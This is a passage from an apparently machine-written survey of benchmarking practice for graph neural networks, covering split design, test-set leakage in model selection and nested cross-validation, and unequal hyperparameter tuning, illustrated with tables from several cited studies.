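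They therefore propose balancing homophily across the folds. Their procedure sorts the nodes into ten bins by homophily, then by class within each bin, and assigns them to the folds in turn. With seven models on 15 datasets, scores varied less between these folds than between random ones in most cases, while balancing the classes alone helped little. The standard deviation of four scores is a rough estimate, but the result held when they repeated the experiment with six seeds. A narrower spread between folds does not remove the uncertainty about new nodes, though, because their homophily can't be balanced in advance.

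Jami and colleagues also report that, on eight of the 15 datasets, the best model depended on which of the three ways of drawing folds was used. Some of these changes are trivial, as on PubMed, where GPR-GNN led H2GCN by 0.01 points with random folds and trailed it by 0.11 with class-balanced ones. Others are larger, as on Amazon Computers, where MixHop came first with 91.8% on random folds and fourth with 89.4% on class-balanced ones.

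Repeated splits help separate small, consistent gains from noise. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) compares fixed features with networks pretrained without labels. On Coauthor CS and WikiCS, the differences were close to zero and changed sign from split to split. On Minesweeper, a transformer's advantage was also small, between 0.28 and 0.67 ROC-AUC points, but it was positive on all ten splits. On a single split, an advantage that small could be mistaken for noise.

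A hundred random splits of one graph provide much less information than 100 separate datasets because the test sets overlap. In Shchur and colleagues' study, any two of the random Cora test sets share about 86% of their papers. Wang and colleagues warn that an ordinary paired t-test on overlapping samples of one network can find a difference between equally good models up to half the time. According to *Correcting evaluation bias of relational classifiers with network cross validation*, the problem becomes worse as the test share of the network grows. More splits give a better average for one graph and its labels, but they cannot show what would happen on another graph.

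### One dataset name, two tasks

Scores on the same dataset may come from models trained on very different amounts of data. On Amazon Computers, Shchur and colleagues report 82.6% for a GCN trained on 200 products, 20 from each of ten classes. Luo and colleagues report 93.99% for a GCN trained on 60% of the products, more than 8,000, with 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

Tuning accounts for part of the difference. Luo and colleagues list 89.65% as the previously published GCN score for the 60/20/20 split, so their tuning added more than four points. Jami and colleagues got 88.5% from an untuned GCN trained on half of the products. About six or seven of the 11 points between 82.6% and 93.99% therefore probably come from the extra labels. A new method that scores 90% on this dataset would be excellent if it was trained on 200 labels but mediocre if it was trained on 8,000.

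The citation networks have the same problem. Jami and colleagues trace several protocols for them: the fixed split with 20 papers per class, random splits of the same kind, 100 papers per class, and percentage splits with half or more of the nodes for training. Some research groups published their splits as files, but others only described the procedure, so nobody can reproduce their exact splits.

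The number of labels can also change the ranking. In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024) compared models on graphs from industrial applications, using two fixed random splits of each graph. One split has 10% of the nodes for training and 10% for validation, and the other has 50% and 25%. They tuned all models on validation data. On hm-categories, a network of clothing products, GCN beat GraphSAGE by 61.7% to 56.8% with few labels, but the two nearly tied with many, at 73.4% and 73.3%. On two other datasets, decision trees with information about each node's neighbours came first with few labels, but a GNN overtook them with many.

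### The case for fixed splits

Repeating an experiment over many random splits takes a lot of compute. Two thousand runs are feasible on Cora, but not on a graph with millions of nodes. Random splits also make published scores harder to reuse, since each paper tests on different nodes. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues built the Open Graph Benchmark around one official split per dataset. A compromise is to publish a list of random splits, as Platonov and colleagues did for their heterophilous graphs, so that everyone repeats the experiment on the same ten.

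Sampling error matters little when the test set is large enough. The official split of ogbn-products has about 2.2 million test products, so by the simple formula an accuracy of 78.5% has a standard error of 0.03 points, forty times smaller than on Cora's 1,000 test papers. Links between products make the error larger, but hardly enough to affect a comparison.

The strongest argument for a fixed split is realism. A random split gives training and test nodes the same properties, whereas people usually apply a model to data that differ from what it learned on. Hu and colleagues call random splits unrealistic and say they generally give overly optimistic results. Their dataset ogbn-products is an Amazon graph that was already in use under another name. Recent GNNs had reached 90.4% on that graph with 90% of its nodes for training, while GraphSAGE reached 78.5% with the official split by sales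 rank. The models and the number of labels differ, but the official split clearly leaves more room for improvement.

The realistic way to split molecules is by scaffold, the ring framework at a molecule's core. Molecules with the same scaffold go in the same part of the data, so the test scaffolds don't appear in training. *Graph Label Alignment* (2026) compares the official scaffold splits of six molecule datasets with random splits of the same sizes. GCN's ROC-AUC was lower with the scaffold split on five of the six. Each score comes from a single untuned run, so the pattern across datasets is more reliable than the difference on any one of them.

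### Splitting by time

In many applications the known labels are older than the nodes that need predictions. A random split mixes the two periods, so the model can learn from nodes that would not yet have existed at prediction time. Bazhenov and colleagues measured the effect on ten GraphLand datasets whose nodes they could order by time. They trained on the oldest 50% of the nodes, validated on the next 25% and tested on the newest 25%. They then compared the results with a random split of the same sizes, to separate the effect of time from that of the number of labels.

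They ran the temporal split both transductively and inductively. Only the inductive version hides the later nodes and their edges during training, as in real use.

The table shows the two best models from the main results. GT is a GNN with transformer-style attention over neighbours only. "Trees" is LightGBM, a decision-tree method, with averages and extremes of the neighbours' features as extra inputs. The score is accuracy for pokec-regions, average precision for tolokers-2 and web-fraud, and percentage of variation explained for the other datasets.

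| Dataset | Random split | Split by time, transductive | Split by time, inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| pokec-regions (users' home regions) | GT 50.1, GAT 46.7 | GT 25.1, GAT 20.4 | GT 17.2, GAT 13.4 |
| twitch-views (streamers' audiences) | GCN 77.1, GAT 76.1 | GCN 68.2, GAT 66.3 | GCN 63.6, GAT 61.4 |
| avazu-ctr (clicks on adverts) | GAT 35.7, trees 35.4 | GAT 39.2, trees 38.7 | GAT 37.2, GraphSAGE 36.8 |
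| hm-prices (clothing prices) | GAT 81.7, GT 80.9 | trees 71.4, GAT 70.8 | GAT 69.7, trees 68.9 |
| web-fraud (fraudulent websites) | GraphSAGE 20.5, GAT 20.4 | GAT 16.5, GraphSAGE 16.0 | GraphSAGE 13.9, GAT 12.0 |
| tolokers-2 (banned crowd workers) | GAT 63.8, trees 62.2 | GCN 46.7, GAT 38.6 | trees 45.5, GCN 32.4 |

The GNN scores fell with the temporal split on nine of the ten datasets, often by ten points or more, and usually fell further in the inductive setting. Only avazu-ctr became easier. On pokec-regions, using the random-split accuracy to predict real performance would give a figure almost three times what the best model achieves.

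The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. On six of the ten datasets, the same model led in all three settings. On three others, including hm-prices and web-fraud, the leading model changed, but the gaps between the leaders were mostly about as small as the variation between seeds. The only clear change was on tolokers-2, where GAT, GCN and the trees each led in one setting.

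That change rests on little data. The temporal test set of tolokers-2 contains about 2,950 workers, and only 8.6% of them are banned, compared with 21.8% in the random split, so the scores depend on roughly 250 banned workers. In the inductive setting, GCN's standard deviation over ten seeds was eight points. The lower ban rate also explains part of the drop in scores, because random guessing has an average precision equal to the ban rate.

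Other studies found a similar mix. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) covers the prediction of cascades, the chains of reposts or citations that follow a post or paper. On APS, a dataset of physics papers, the best model changed from CasFlow to CasTemp when a split by time replaced the random one. On three other datasets, the best model stayed the same, but the models in second and third place changed.

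Splitting by time does not settle whether the model may see later, unlabelled data during training, and papers often leave this unclear. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, Maganti (2026) tested both options on Elliptic, a dataset of Bitcoin transactions in 49 time steps, some of them labelled as fraud. The training data end at step 34. Maganti trained GraphSAGE twice with each of ten seeds, once with the later transactions present but unlabelled, and once without them. The F1 score, which combines the share of frauds a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.294 with the later transactions and 0.689 without them. An MLP scored 0.549, so this choice determines whether GraphSAGE ranks below or above the MLP. A random forest that used only the transaction features beat both with 0.821.

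Maganti attributes the whole gap to the model's access to test-period edges, which is doubtful because Elliptic's time steps are not connected, so no later transaction can send a message to a training one. Test-period data more likely affected training through normalisation, which rescales values using averages over all the nodes in a pass. The transductive score is also far below the 0.70 to 0.77 that earlier papers published for GNNs under similar conditions, which suggests a problem with that run. Still, the experiment shows that "split by time" does not fully describe a protocol.

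A split by time also gives only one division of the data. Maganti addresses this by reporting a score for every test step. After step 42, the share of fraud drops from 11.6% to 0.3% and the GNNs nearly stop detecting it. A single average over the test period hides this failure. Moving the cut-off date and retraining would be a more thorough check, because it would also change the training data.

### Choosing a split

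Researchers should split the data to match the model's intended use. If people will apply the model to later nodes, new kinds of molecules or less popular products, researchers should test it on those cases, publish the split, and state whether the test nodes and their edges were present during training. When splitting by date, several cut-off dates are better than one if the data cover a long enough period.

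If no such order exists, the number of splits needed depends on the size of the test set and the number of training labels. At an accuracy of 82%, a standard error of 0.25 percentage points requires about 24,000 independent test nodes. With a test set of that size and a large training set, one fixed random split is enough, and it keeps scores comparable between papers. With a smaller test set, or only a few dozen labels per class, researchers should publish at least ten random splits and run every method on all of them. For Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the usual split should be at most one of the ten.

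Whichever split researchers use, they should list the number of training labels next to the dataset's name in the results table. If they recommend a method for graphs in general, they should test it with few labels and with many, because the best model may differ between the two.

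## Keep the test data out of model selection

A well-chosen split protects a comparison only if nobody uses the test part to choose the model. This is easy on a large dataset with an official test set, but most graph classification datasets are small and have none. MUTAG has only 188 graphs, and PROTEINS has 1,113. Researchers therefore use ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out each tenth of the graphs in turn and trains the model on the rest. Many papers have used the same held-out accuracy both to pick the best configuration and to report how good it is.

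### One number for two jobs

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018), the paper that introduced GIN, openly describes using the same data for model selection and testing. GIN's developers tried eight combinations of width, batch size and dropout on each molecule or protein dataset and four on each social one. They measured accuracy on the held-out fold during training, averaged it over the ten folds, and selected the single epoch with the best average. They reported the best averages as test accuracies, although they had no separate test set.

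They argued that choosing a model on a separate validation set would be extremely unstable because the set would be tiny, with only 18 graphs for MUTAG. At 90% accuracy, a score on 18 graphs has a standard error of seven percentage points, so the choice would be close to random. That is a good argument against relying on one small validation set, but the winning average is still not a test score.

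There is also a more generous version of the rule. Write $P_{k,i}$ for the accuracy on fold $k$ after epoch $i$. GIN's developers used one epoch for all folds, while others let each fold have its own best epoch, which can only raise the result:

$$\max_i \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} P_{k,i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \max_i P_{k,i}.$$

In an example with two folds and three epochs, fold 1 scores 70, 74 and 72, and fold 2 scores 76, 71 and 72. The averages per epoch are 73, 72.5 and 72, so the GIN rule gives 73. The same two training runs give (74 + 76)/2 = 75 if the best epoch is chosen separately for each fold, and 72 if the decision to stop after the third epoch was made in advance.

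*Line Graph Vietoris-Rips Persistence Diagram for Topological Graph Representation Learning* (2024) reports its results under both rules, and its own models rank first under each. This is some evidence for its ranking of the methods, but it does not make the scores comparable with scores from a separate test set.

### The size of the bias

Suppose 32 configurations of a model are equally good, and each would classify 75% of all proteins correctly in the long run. Measured on the 1,113 graphs of PROTEINS, each accuracy has a standard error of

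$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{1113}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 points. The 32 measured accuracies scatter around 75%, and the researcher keeps the highest. The largest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.07 standard deviations above the centre. The winner therefore seems to reach about 77.7%, which is 2.7 points better than it is.

Real configurations are not independent, because a protein that is hard for one version of GIN is usually hard for the others. Errors that all configurations share cannot favour any of them. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation $\rho$, the bias is roughly

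$$m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $m_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias on PROTEINS to about 1.3 points. It also shrinks if some configurations are clearly worse than others, since fewer of them can win by luck.

The bias from selecting models on test data depends more on the number of graphs than on the number of configurations. Going from 32 to 72 independent configurations raises the bias on PROTEINS from 2.7 to 3.1 points. With 32 configurations, the bias is 4.7 points on the 188 graphs of MUTAG, at 89% accuracy, and 1.3 points on the 4,110 graphs of NCI1, at 80% accuracy.

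When there are few cases, using test data in selection can greatly inflate measured accuracy. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, compares two ways of selecting on 60 cases from two equal classes. Selection on all the data gave 56 correct predictions out of 60, while selection within the training data alone gave 31, about what guessing would give.

### Two nested loops

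The remedy, called nested cross-validation, is to repeat the whole selection inside each training part. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) traces the idea to about 2005. Varma and Simon then reported the bias of tuned cross-validation and proposed nesting as an almost unbiased alternative. Early work came from bioinformatics, where small samples make the bias largest.

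Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019) brought the procedure to graph classification in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*. On PROTEINS, it works like this:

1. Divide the 1,113 graphs into ten folds of about 111, each with the same class proportions, and set one fold aside as the test data.
2. Divide the other 1,002 graphs into about 902 for training and 100 for validation.
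3. Train every configuration in the grid once on the 902 graphs, and keep the one that does best on the 100.
4. Train that configuration three more times on the 1,002 graphs, each time holding back a random tenth to decide when to stop. Average the three accuracies on the test fold, which reduces the effect of unlucky initial weights.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with each of the other nine folds as test data, and report the mean and standard deviation of the ten results.

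The inner loop handles selection and the outer loop handles assessment. The validation accuracy in step 3 is still badly biased. With 100 graphs its standard error is 4.3 points, so the best of 32 equally good, independent configurations would look about nine points too good. That accuracy is not reported, however, so the noise does harm only when it leads to a poor choice, and the accuracy on the test fold then reflects that choice.

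The selected configuration may differ between folds. The final score therefore estimates how well an architecture such as GIN performs when tuned with this grid and selection rule, rather than how well any single trained network performs.

Errica and colleagues re-evaluated five GNNs and a structure-agnostic baseline on four chemical datasets and five social ones, using two kinds of node features for the social datasets. Each hyperparameter grid had 32 to 72 configurations, so one model on one dataset took 350 to 750 training runs. The study took more than 47,000 runs in total, and the researchers stopped any run that needed more than 72 hours.

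### The audit

Before re-running five models, Errica and colleagues checked how the original papers had obtained their scores. The models were GIN, GraphSAGE, DGCNN (which sorts the nodes before the final prediction), DiffPool (which merges nodes into clusters) and ECC (which learns separate weights for different edge labels). GraphSAGE's developers had not tried it on graph classification. Its scores on that task came from the DiffPool and GIN papers, neither of which provided the code used to produce them.

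Of the other four models, only DGCNN clearly reported accuracy on test data. GIN reported validation accuracy, and the papers and code for DiffPool and ECC did not make clear which they reported. None of the four came with code for model selection.

The audit also found smaller faults. DiffPool's code split the data at random without fixing a seed, so every run produced new folds. DGCNN's developers repeated cross-validation ten times for their own model and averaged the results, which made its score more stable than its competitors'. The audit relied on the published papers and the code available in 2019, so it cannot show what the developers did in private, and an unclear paper does not prove that a score was biased.

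### Five models on nine datasets

The table gives percent accuracy on the chemical datasets, with the standard deviation over the ten test folds. On DD, PROTEINS and NCI1, the baseline counts the nodes of each type and passes the counts to a small neural network. On ENZYMES, whose nodes have 18 additional measurements, the baseline is a DeepSets model.

| Model | DD | PROTEINS | ENZYMES | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
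| Baseline without edges | 78.4 ± 4.5 | 75.8 ± 3.7 | 65.2 ± 6.4 | 69.8 ± 2.2 |
| DGCNN | 76.6 ± 4.3 | 72.9 ± 3.5 | 38.9 ± 5.7 | 76.4 ± 1.7 |
| DiffPool | 75.0 ± 3.5 | 73.7 ± 3.5 | 59.5 ± 5.6 | 76.9 ± 1.9 |
| ECC | 72.6 ± 4.1 | 72.3 ± 3.4 | 29.5 ± 8.2 | 76.2 ± 1.4 |
| GIN | 75.3 ± 2.9 | 73.3 ± 4.0 | 59.6 ± 4.5 | 80.0 ± 1.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 72.9 ± 2.0 | 73.0 ± 4.5 | 58.2 ± 6.0 | 76.0 ± 1.8 |

No GNN beat the baseline on DD, PROTEINS or ENZYMES. On DD and PROTEINS, the baseline led the best GNN by about two points, well within the variation between folds, so these results are better treated as ties. On ENZYMES it led by 5.6 points. DGCNN and ECC scored very low there, probably partly because of their hyperparameter grids. DGCNN's grid, for example, included only learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00001, with at most 1,000 epochs.

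On NCI1, by contrast, every GNN beat the baseline by at least six points, and GIN beat it by more than ten. To check whether the baseline was simply too small, Errica and colleagues gave it 10,000 hidden units and no regularisation. It still fitted only about 67% of its training data, while GIN fitted nearly all of it. A baseline of any size represents two molecules with the same atoms identically, so it cannot learn to give them different labels.

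The graphs in the social datasets have no node features. Errica and colleagues tested every model both with the same uninformative feature on all nodes and with each node's degree, the number of its neighbours. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with the degree, and a dash means the model ran out of time or memory.

| Model | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI | REDDIT-B | REDDIT-5K | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
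| Baseline | 50.7 → 70.8 | 36.1 → 49.1 | 72.1 → 82.2 | 35.1 → 52.2 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| DGCNN | 53.3 → 69.2 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 77.1 → 87.8 | 35.7 → 49.2 | 57.4 → 71.2 |
| DiffPool | 68.3 → 68.4 | 45.1 → 45.6 | 76.6 → 89.1 | 34.6 → 53.8 | 67.7 → 68.9 |
| ECC | 67.8 → 67.7 | 44.8 → 43.5 | – | – | – |
| GIN | 66.8 → 71.2 | 42.2 → 48.5 | 87.0 → 89.9 | 53.8 → 56.1 | 75.9 → 75.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 69.9 → 68.8 | 47.2 → 47.6 | 86.1 → 84.3 | 49.9 → 50.0 | 71.6 → 73.9 |

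Adding node degree as a feature changed the ranking. On IMDB-BINARY, the baseline rose from last place to second, GIN rose from fourth to first, and GraphSAGE fell from first to fourth. On IMDB-MULTI, the baseline rose from last to first. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so a baseline that receives it has some information about the graph's structure. Most GNNs gained less because they can already compute the degree. If every node has the feature value 1, a single layer that sums over the neighbours gives the degree. That may be why most of the models were selected with about one layer fewer when the degree was provided.

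GIN gives the clearest comparison between original and re-run scores. The original GIN experiments used node degrees as features on the IMDB and COLLAB graphs and a constant feature on the REDDIT graphs, so the table uses the re-run with the same features for each dataset.

| Dataset | GIN, published | GIN, re-run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 76.2 | 73.3 | 2.9 |
| NCI1 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
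| IMDB-BINARY | 75.1 | 71.2 | 3.9 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 52.3 | 48.5 | 3.8 |
| REDDIT-B | 92.4 | 87.0 | 5.4 |
| REDDIT-5K | 57.5 | 53.8 | 3.7 |
| COLLAB | 80.2 | 75.6 | 4.6 |

The published score is higher all seven times, by 3.9 points on average. Selection does not explain the whole difference. On COLLAB, with 5,000 graphs, the standard error is only 0.6 points. Even if four configurations and 350 epochs amounted to 1,400 independent candidates, luck in the held-out graphs would add about two points, less than half the gap on that dataset. The re-run also trained on about 81% of the graphs, against 90% in the original, and used a different grid and different folds. But Errica and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own experiment, where the average validation accuracy was never below the average test accuracy.

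### What later work confirmed and revised

Several years later, the result on NCI1 has held up very well. Von Moos and colleagues tested their decision trees with the same outer loop and a ten-fold inner one. On NCI1, the trees almost exactly matched the baseline's accuracy when given node features alone, and GIN's when given the structure too. On PROTEINS, adding the structure raised accuracy only from 76.6% to 77.3%, with a standard deviation of about four points, so there is still little sign that the edges help.

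The claim that GNNs cannot beat the baseline was about five models, and newer ones have done better. *Local Vertex Colouring Graph Neural Networks* (2024) kept the protocol of Errica and colleagues and copied their scores. Its best network beat the baseline on four of five datasets. The five include DD, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, where the older GNNs had failed, so it must have beaten the baseline on at least two of those three.

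ENZYMES is the most doubtful case. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (2024) compared baselines with GNNs on 16 datasets and found a minimal gap on about half of them, which supports the general warning from 2019. But it lists ENZYMES and NCI1 among the datasets with huge gaps. Its baseline on ENZYMES appears to be the node-count model rather than DeepSets, which would explain part of the difference. Dwivedi and colleagues' GCN matched the 2019 baseline, though on different folds. These results suggest that a well-trained GNN can match the edge-free model on ENZYMES, but a large, clear lead over a strong edge-free model has yet to be shown.

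Evaluation practice has changed less than the advice about it. Three years after the audit, *Understanding and Extending Subgraph GNNs by Rethinking Their Symmetries* (2022) still followed the GIN procedure, picking the best average among eight configurations and 350 epochs. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) keeps a test set but uses ten random 80/10/10 splits. These leave about 35% of the graphs untested, while ten folds test each graph once, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Errica and colleagues. *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses the inner 90/10 holdout and reports a 26% improvement on ENZYMES, but its seven baselines don't include a model that ignores edges, the kind that performed best on ENZYMES in 2019.

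Mixing the protocols can reverse a conclusion. In a table of published results, von Moos and colleagues list GIN twice on COLLAB, at 75.6% from the nested re-run and at 80.2% from the older procedure. Their trees, tested with nested loops, score just under 80%, four points above the first GIN result and slightly below the second.

### Choosing the epoch on test data

Some researchers tune their hyperparameters properly but then report results from the epoch with the highest test score. This choice is easy to overlook because it is often made in a few lines of the training code. Two audits from autumn 2026 measured how much it raises reported scores in anomaly detection, where a model must rank unusual cases above normal ones.

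*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (Lu and Yan, 2026) tested 12 detectors from the UB-GOLD benchmark, all trained only on normal graphs, on nine datasets. It compared two saved states of the same training run: the last one, and the one with the best test score. The state chosen on test labels scored 5.12 ROC-AUC points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.97 to 6.24.

Some of that gain is real, since a model can get worse late in training. To separate the real gain from the bias, Lu and Yan split the test graphs in half on eight of the datasets. A state chosen on one half beat the last state by 2.86 points on the other half. Choosing and scoring on the same half added another 3.64 points, which is the bias. Even the 2.86 points can't be gained in practice, because a user of such a detector has no labelled anomalies with which to find the better state. With the labels shuffled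 at random, so that there was nothing to detect, the best recorded state still beat the last one by 3.80 points.

The UB-GOLD paper states that its hyperparameters were tuned on test data and calls its results upper bounds, but it does not mention checkpoint selection. Lu and Yan examined 14 other code bases and found selection on test labels in eight, though they do not claim that every published number came from that code. The same two detectors were the top two under every selection rule, but their order changed. CVTGAD led SIGNET 76.1 to 74.7 when selection used test labels and trailed it 71.1 to 71.6 when selection used only normal graphs.

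The leading method changed with the selection rule in *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner*, a study of anomalous node detection by Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026). They ran three detectors with ten seeds each on seven graphs and scored every run twice, at its best epoch on the test data and at its best epoch on the validation data. With the test rule, their own detector OUTPOST and the older NSReg led on three graphs each. With the validation rule, NSReg led on five and OUTPOST on two. On Amazon Computers, OUTPOST was 1.4 points ahead under the test rule and 1.4 points behind under the validation rule. The finding is more credible because the stricter rule hurt the researchers' own method.

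Choosing the epoch by test score instead of validation score raised OUTPOST's results by 4.5 to 8.0 points on three graphs whose "anomalies" were small classes that researchers had relabelled. The gain was only 0.2 to 1.4 points on three graphs with real fraud, where scores varied less between epochs. Scores that vary more have higher peaks, which can make a useless component look useful. On Amazon Photo, removing one part of OUTPOST's training seemed to lower the score by 3.8 points at the best test epoch. At the epoch chosen on validation data, the drop was 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

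### When a single loop is enough

*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018) compared the algorithms that nested and single-loop cross-validation would pick from 12 classification algorithms on 115 real datasets. The single loop gave biased accuracy estimates, but the algorithm it chose was about as good for all practical purposes. If the bias is similar for every algorithm, their ranking stays the same.

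Their argument assumes that the algorithms have few hyperparameters. GNNs have many, and the number of epochs acts as one more. The methods in a graph paper also don't always get the same number of attempts. A new model with 32 configurations would score up to 2.7 points higher on PROTEINS than an equally good baseline with one. Readers also compare scores across papers, so a biased estimate can mislead them even if the ranking within its own table is right. The argument therefore suits somebody choosing among several lightly tuned models for their own data, but not a published results table.

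Keeping the test data out of model selection also takes less extra computation than it might seem. A single ten-fold loop over 32 configurations takes 320 training runs, and the design of Errica and colleagues, with one inner holdout and three final runs per fold, takes 350. Only a full inner cross-validation multiplies the number of runs, and it is most useful on the smallest datasets, where training is fast. On MUTAG, ten inner folds would evaluate each configuration on all 169 or so graphs outside the test fold instead of on 17, which would answer most of the objection that led GIN's developers to do without a test set.

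## Tune every method with the same budget

A comparison with sound splits and an untouched test set can still favour the new method if that method was tuned more. Tuning on validation data is legitimate, and more of it usually gives a better score. People who propose a new method tune it throughout its development, because each variant they try and discard counts as a tuning trial. For the older methods, they often copy published scores that came from trying only a few settings.

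On Roman-Empire, a network of words from a Wikipedia article, most of the published gap between GCN and Polynormer, a graph transformer from 2024, disappeared when Luo and colleagues retuned both models. The published accuracies were 92.55% for Polynormer and 73.69% for GCN, a gap of almost 19 points. After retuning, Polynormer reached 92.66% and GCN 91.27%, a gap of 1.4 points, so the published gap is not strong evidence for attention.

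### Three classic GNNs on 18 datasets

A 2024 study compares GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT with up to seven graph transformers on 18 node classification datasets. Eight of the graphs are homophilous, six are heterophilous, and four are large, with 130,000 to 2.4 million nodes. The hyperparameter search for the classic GNNs covered six settings.

| Setting | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 3 |
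| Width (length of each node's vector) | 64, 256, 512 | 3 |
| Depth (number of layers) | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Dropout rate | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 4 |
| Normalisation (rescaling each layer's values) | none, across nodes, within each node's vector | 3 |
| Residual connections | no, yes | 2 |

Combining all the values gives 3 × 3 × 10 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 2,160 configurations for one model on one dataset. For the heterophilous graphs, Luo and colleagues added depths of 12, 15 and 20, which raises the number to 2,808. Three models on 18 datasets come to 128,304 configurations. At ten minutes each, these would take more than three months on their workstation's eight graphics cards, before any repeats with other seeds.

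They probably did not run all 2,160 combinations. For an early version of the study, they picked subsets of the grid based on experience. They describe the later search as more detailed but do not state how many combinations it covered. Their chosen settings also include learning rates outside the stated range (0.0005 on ogbn-arxiv and the social network pokec, and 0.003 on ogbn-products). They chose each configuration by its validation score and averaged the test scores of five runs with different seeds.

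The table shows seven of the 18 datasets. For each, it gives the classic GNN that did best after retuning and the transformer with the best published score. Most of the published scores, including those for the classic GNNs, come from the papers that proposed Polynormer and SGFormer. Scores are ROC-AUC for Minesweeper and ogbn-proteins and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Classic GNN | Published | Retuned | Transformer | Published | Retuned |
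|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.60 | 85.10 | SGFormer | 84.50 | 84.82 |
| WikiCS | GAT | 76.91 | 81.07 | Polynormer | 80.10 | 80.26 |
| Roman-Empire | GCN | 73.69 | 91.27 | Polynormer | 92.55 | 92.66 |
| Minesweeper | GCN | 89.75 | 97.86 | Polynormer | 97.46 | 97.49 |
| ogbn-proteins | GAT | 72.02 | 85.01 | SGFormer | 79.53 | 79.92 |
| ogbn-products | GraphSAGE | 78.29 | 83.89 | Polynormer | 83.82 | 83.82 |
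| pokec | GCN | 75.45 | 86.33 | Polynormer | 86.10 | 86.06 |

A classic GNN had the highest score on 17 of the 18 datasets, all except Roman-Empire, but that count combines three models. GCN led on ten, GAT on four and GraphSAGE on three. On 11 of the 17, the best classic GNN was less than half a point ahead of the best transformer, and the lead was much larger than the variation between runs only on ogbn-proteins. The study is good evidence that tuned classic GNNs match graph transformers on these datasets, but weak evidence that they are better.

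### Where the gains came from

Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time from the tuned models. On Roman-Empire, GCN fell from 91.27% to 90.53% without normalisation, to 85.10% without dropout and to 74.84% without residual connections. The last figure is close to the published 73.69%, so residual connections account for most of the 17.6-point gain.

A residual connection passes a node's own vector around the averaging step. In this study it has its own weights $W_r$. Leaving out normalisation and dropout, the GCN update becomes

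$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\Big(h_v^{(l-1)}\,W_r^{(l)} + \Big[c_{vv}\,h_v^{(l-1)} + \sum_{u \sim v} c_{uv}\,h_u^{(l-1)}\Big]\,W^{(l)}\Big).$$

The new first term matters when a node differs from its neighbours. Suppose every word in a chain has two neighbours, so every coefficient $c$ is 1/3. Word $p$ has the vector (1, 0), and both its neighbours have (0, 1). Word $q$ has the vector (0, 1), and its neighbours have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The expression in square brackets is (1/3, 2/3) for both words, so an ordinary GCN layer gives them the same output. The added term is (1, 0)$W_r$ for $p$ and (0, 1)$W_r$ for $q$, so the new layer can give them different outputs. GraphSAGE already has separate weights for a node's own vector, and its published score on Roman-Empire was already 85.74%.

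The gain on Cora has other causes, since the chosen GCN uses neither residual connections nor normalisation. Without dropout it still reaches 83.46%, so the improvement from 81.6% to that figure must come from width, depth, learning rate and length of training. Kipf and Welling's network had 16 hidden units, while the narrowest one in the new grid has 64.

Depth helped mostly on the heterophilous graphs. On Roman-Empire, all three models had nine or ten layers after tuning. GCN did no better there with 12, 15 or 20 layers, scoring between 90.4% and 90.7%. Normalisation mattered most on the large graphs. Without it, GraphSAGE and GAT each lost almost five points on ogbn-proteins.

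### What the transformers gained

Retuning only the classic GNNs would have given them the unfair advantage that the transformers had before, so Luo and colleagues retrained the transformers too. They used the same search ranges for the shared settings, and the ranges from each transformer's own paper for the settings specific to that model.

The transformers gained much less. In the tables, the median gain is 0.3 points across the 104 transformer-dataset pairs with both a published and a retuned score, compared with 3.1 points across the 54 pairs for classic GNNs. Every classic GNN improved on every dataset. Polynormer's score never changed by more than 1.1 points, which makes sense because the shared ranges are those its developers had used for it.

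Some transformers also had weak published scores. SGFormer's score rose by 8.7 points on pokec, 7.4 on ogbn-products and 6.6 on WikiCS, and NodeFormer's rose by 10.3 on Roman-Empire. Of the 104 pairs, 18 gained at least a point. Copied scores can therefore understate the performance of any method, old or new, that is not the subject of the paper.

The transformer search also has visible gaps. In 17 pairs, the retuned score is lower than the published one. Most of these drops are tiny, but NAGphormer lost 1.2 points on Cora and 1.4 on ogbn-proteins. A search that included the published settings and trained the model in the same way should have recovered the published score, within noise. In five other pairs, the two entries have identical means and standard deviations, which suggests that the "retuned" entry is a copy. A more thorough search might have raised some transformers by a few tenths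 of a point, enough to change the leader on several datasets, but it would hardly restore the differences reported earlier.

### Six techniques on 14 graph-level datasets

The same group then studied tasks in which each example is a separate graph. In *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, Luo, Shi and Wu (2025) added six common techniques to GCN, GIN and GatedGCN, which learns how much of each neighbour's vector to let through. The techniques are edge features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections, positional encodings and a small two-layer feed-forward network after each message-passing step. They call the result GNN+ and treat each technique as a setting that the search can switch on or off.

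For a GCN with everything except positional encodings, which join the input features, one layer is

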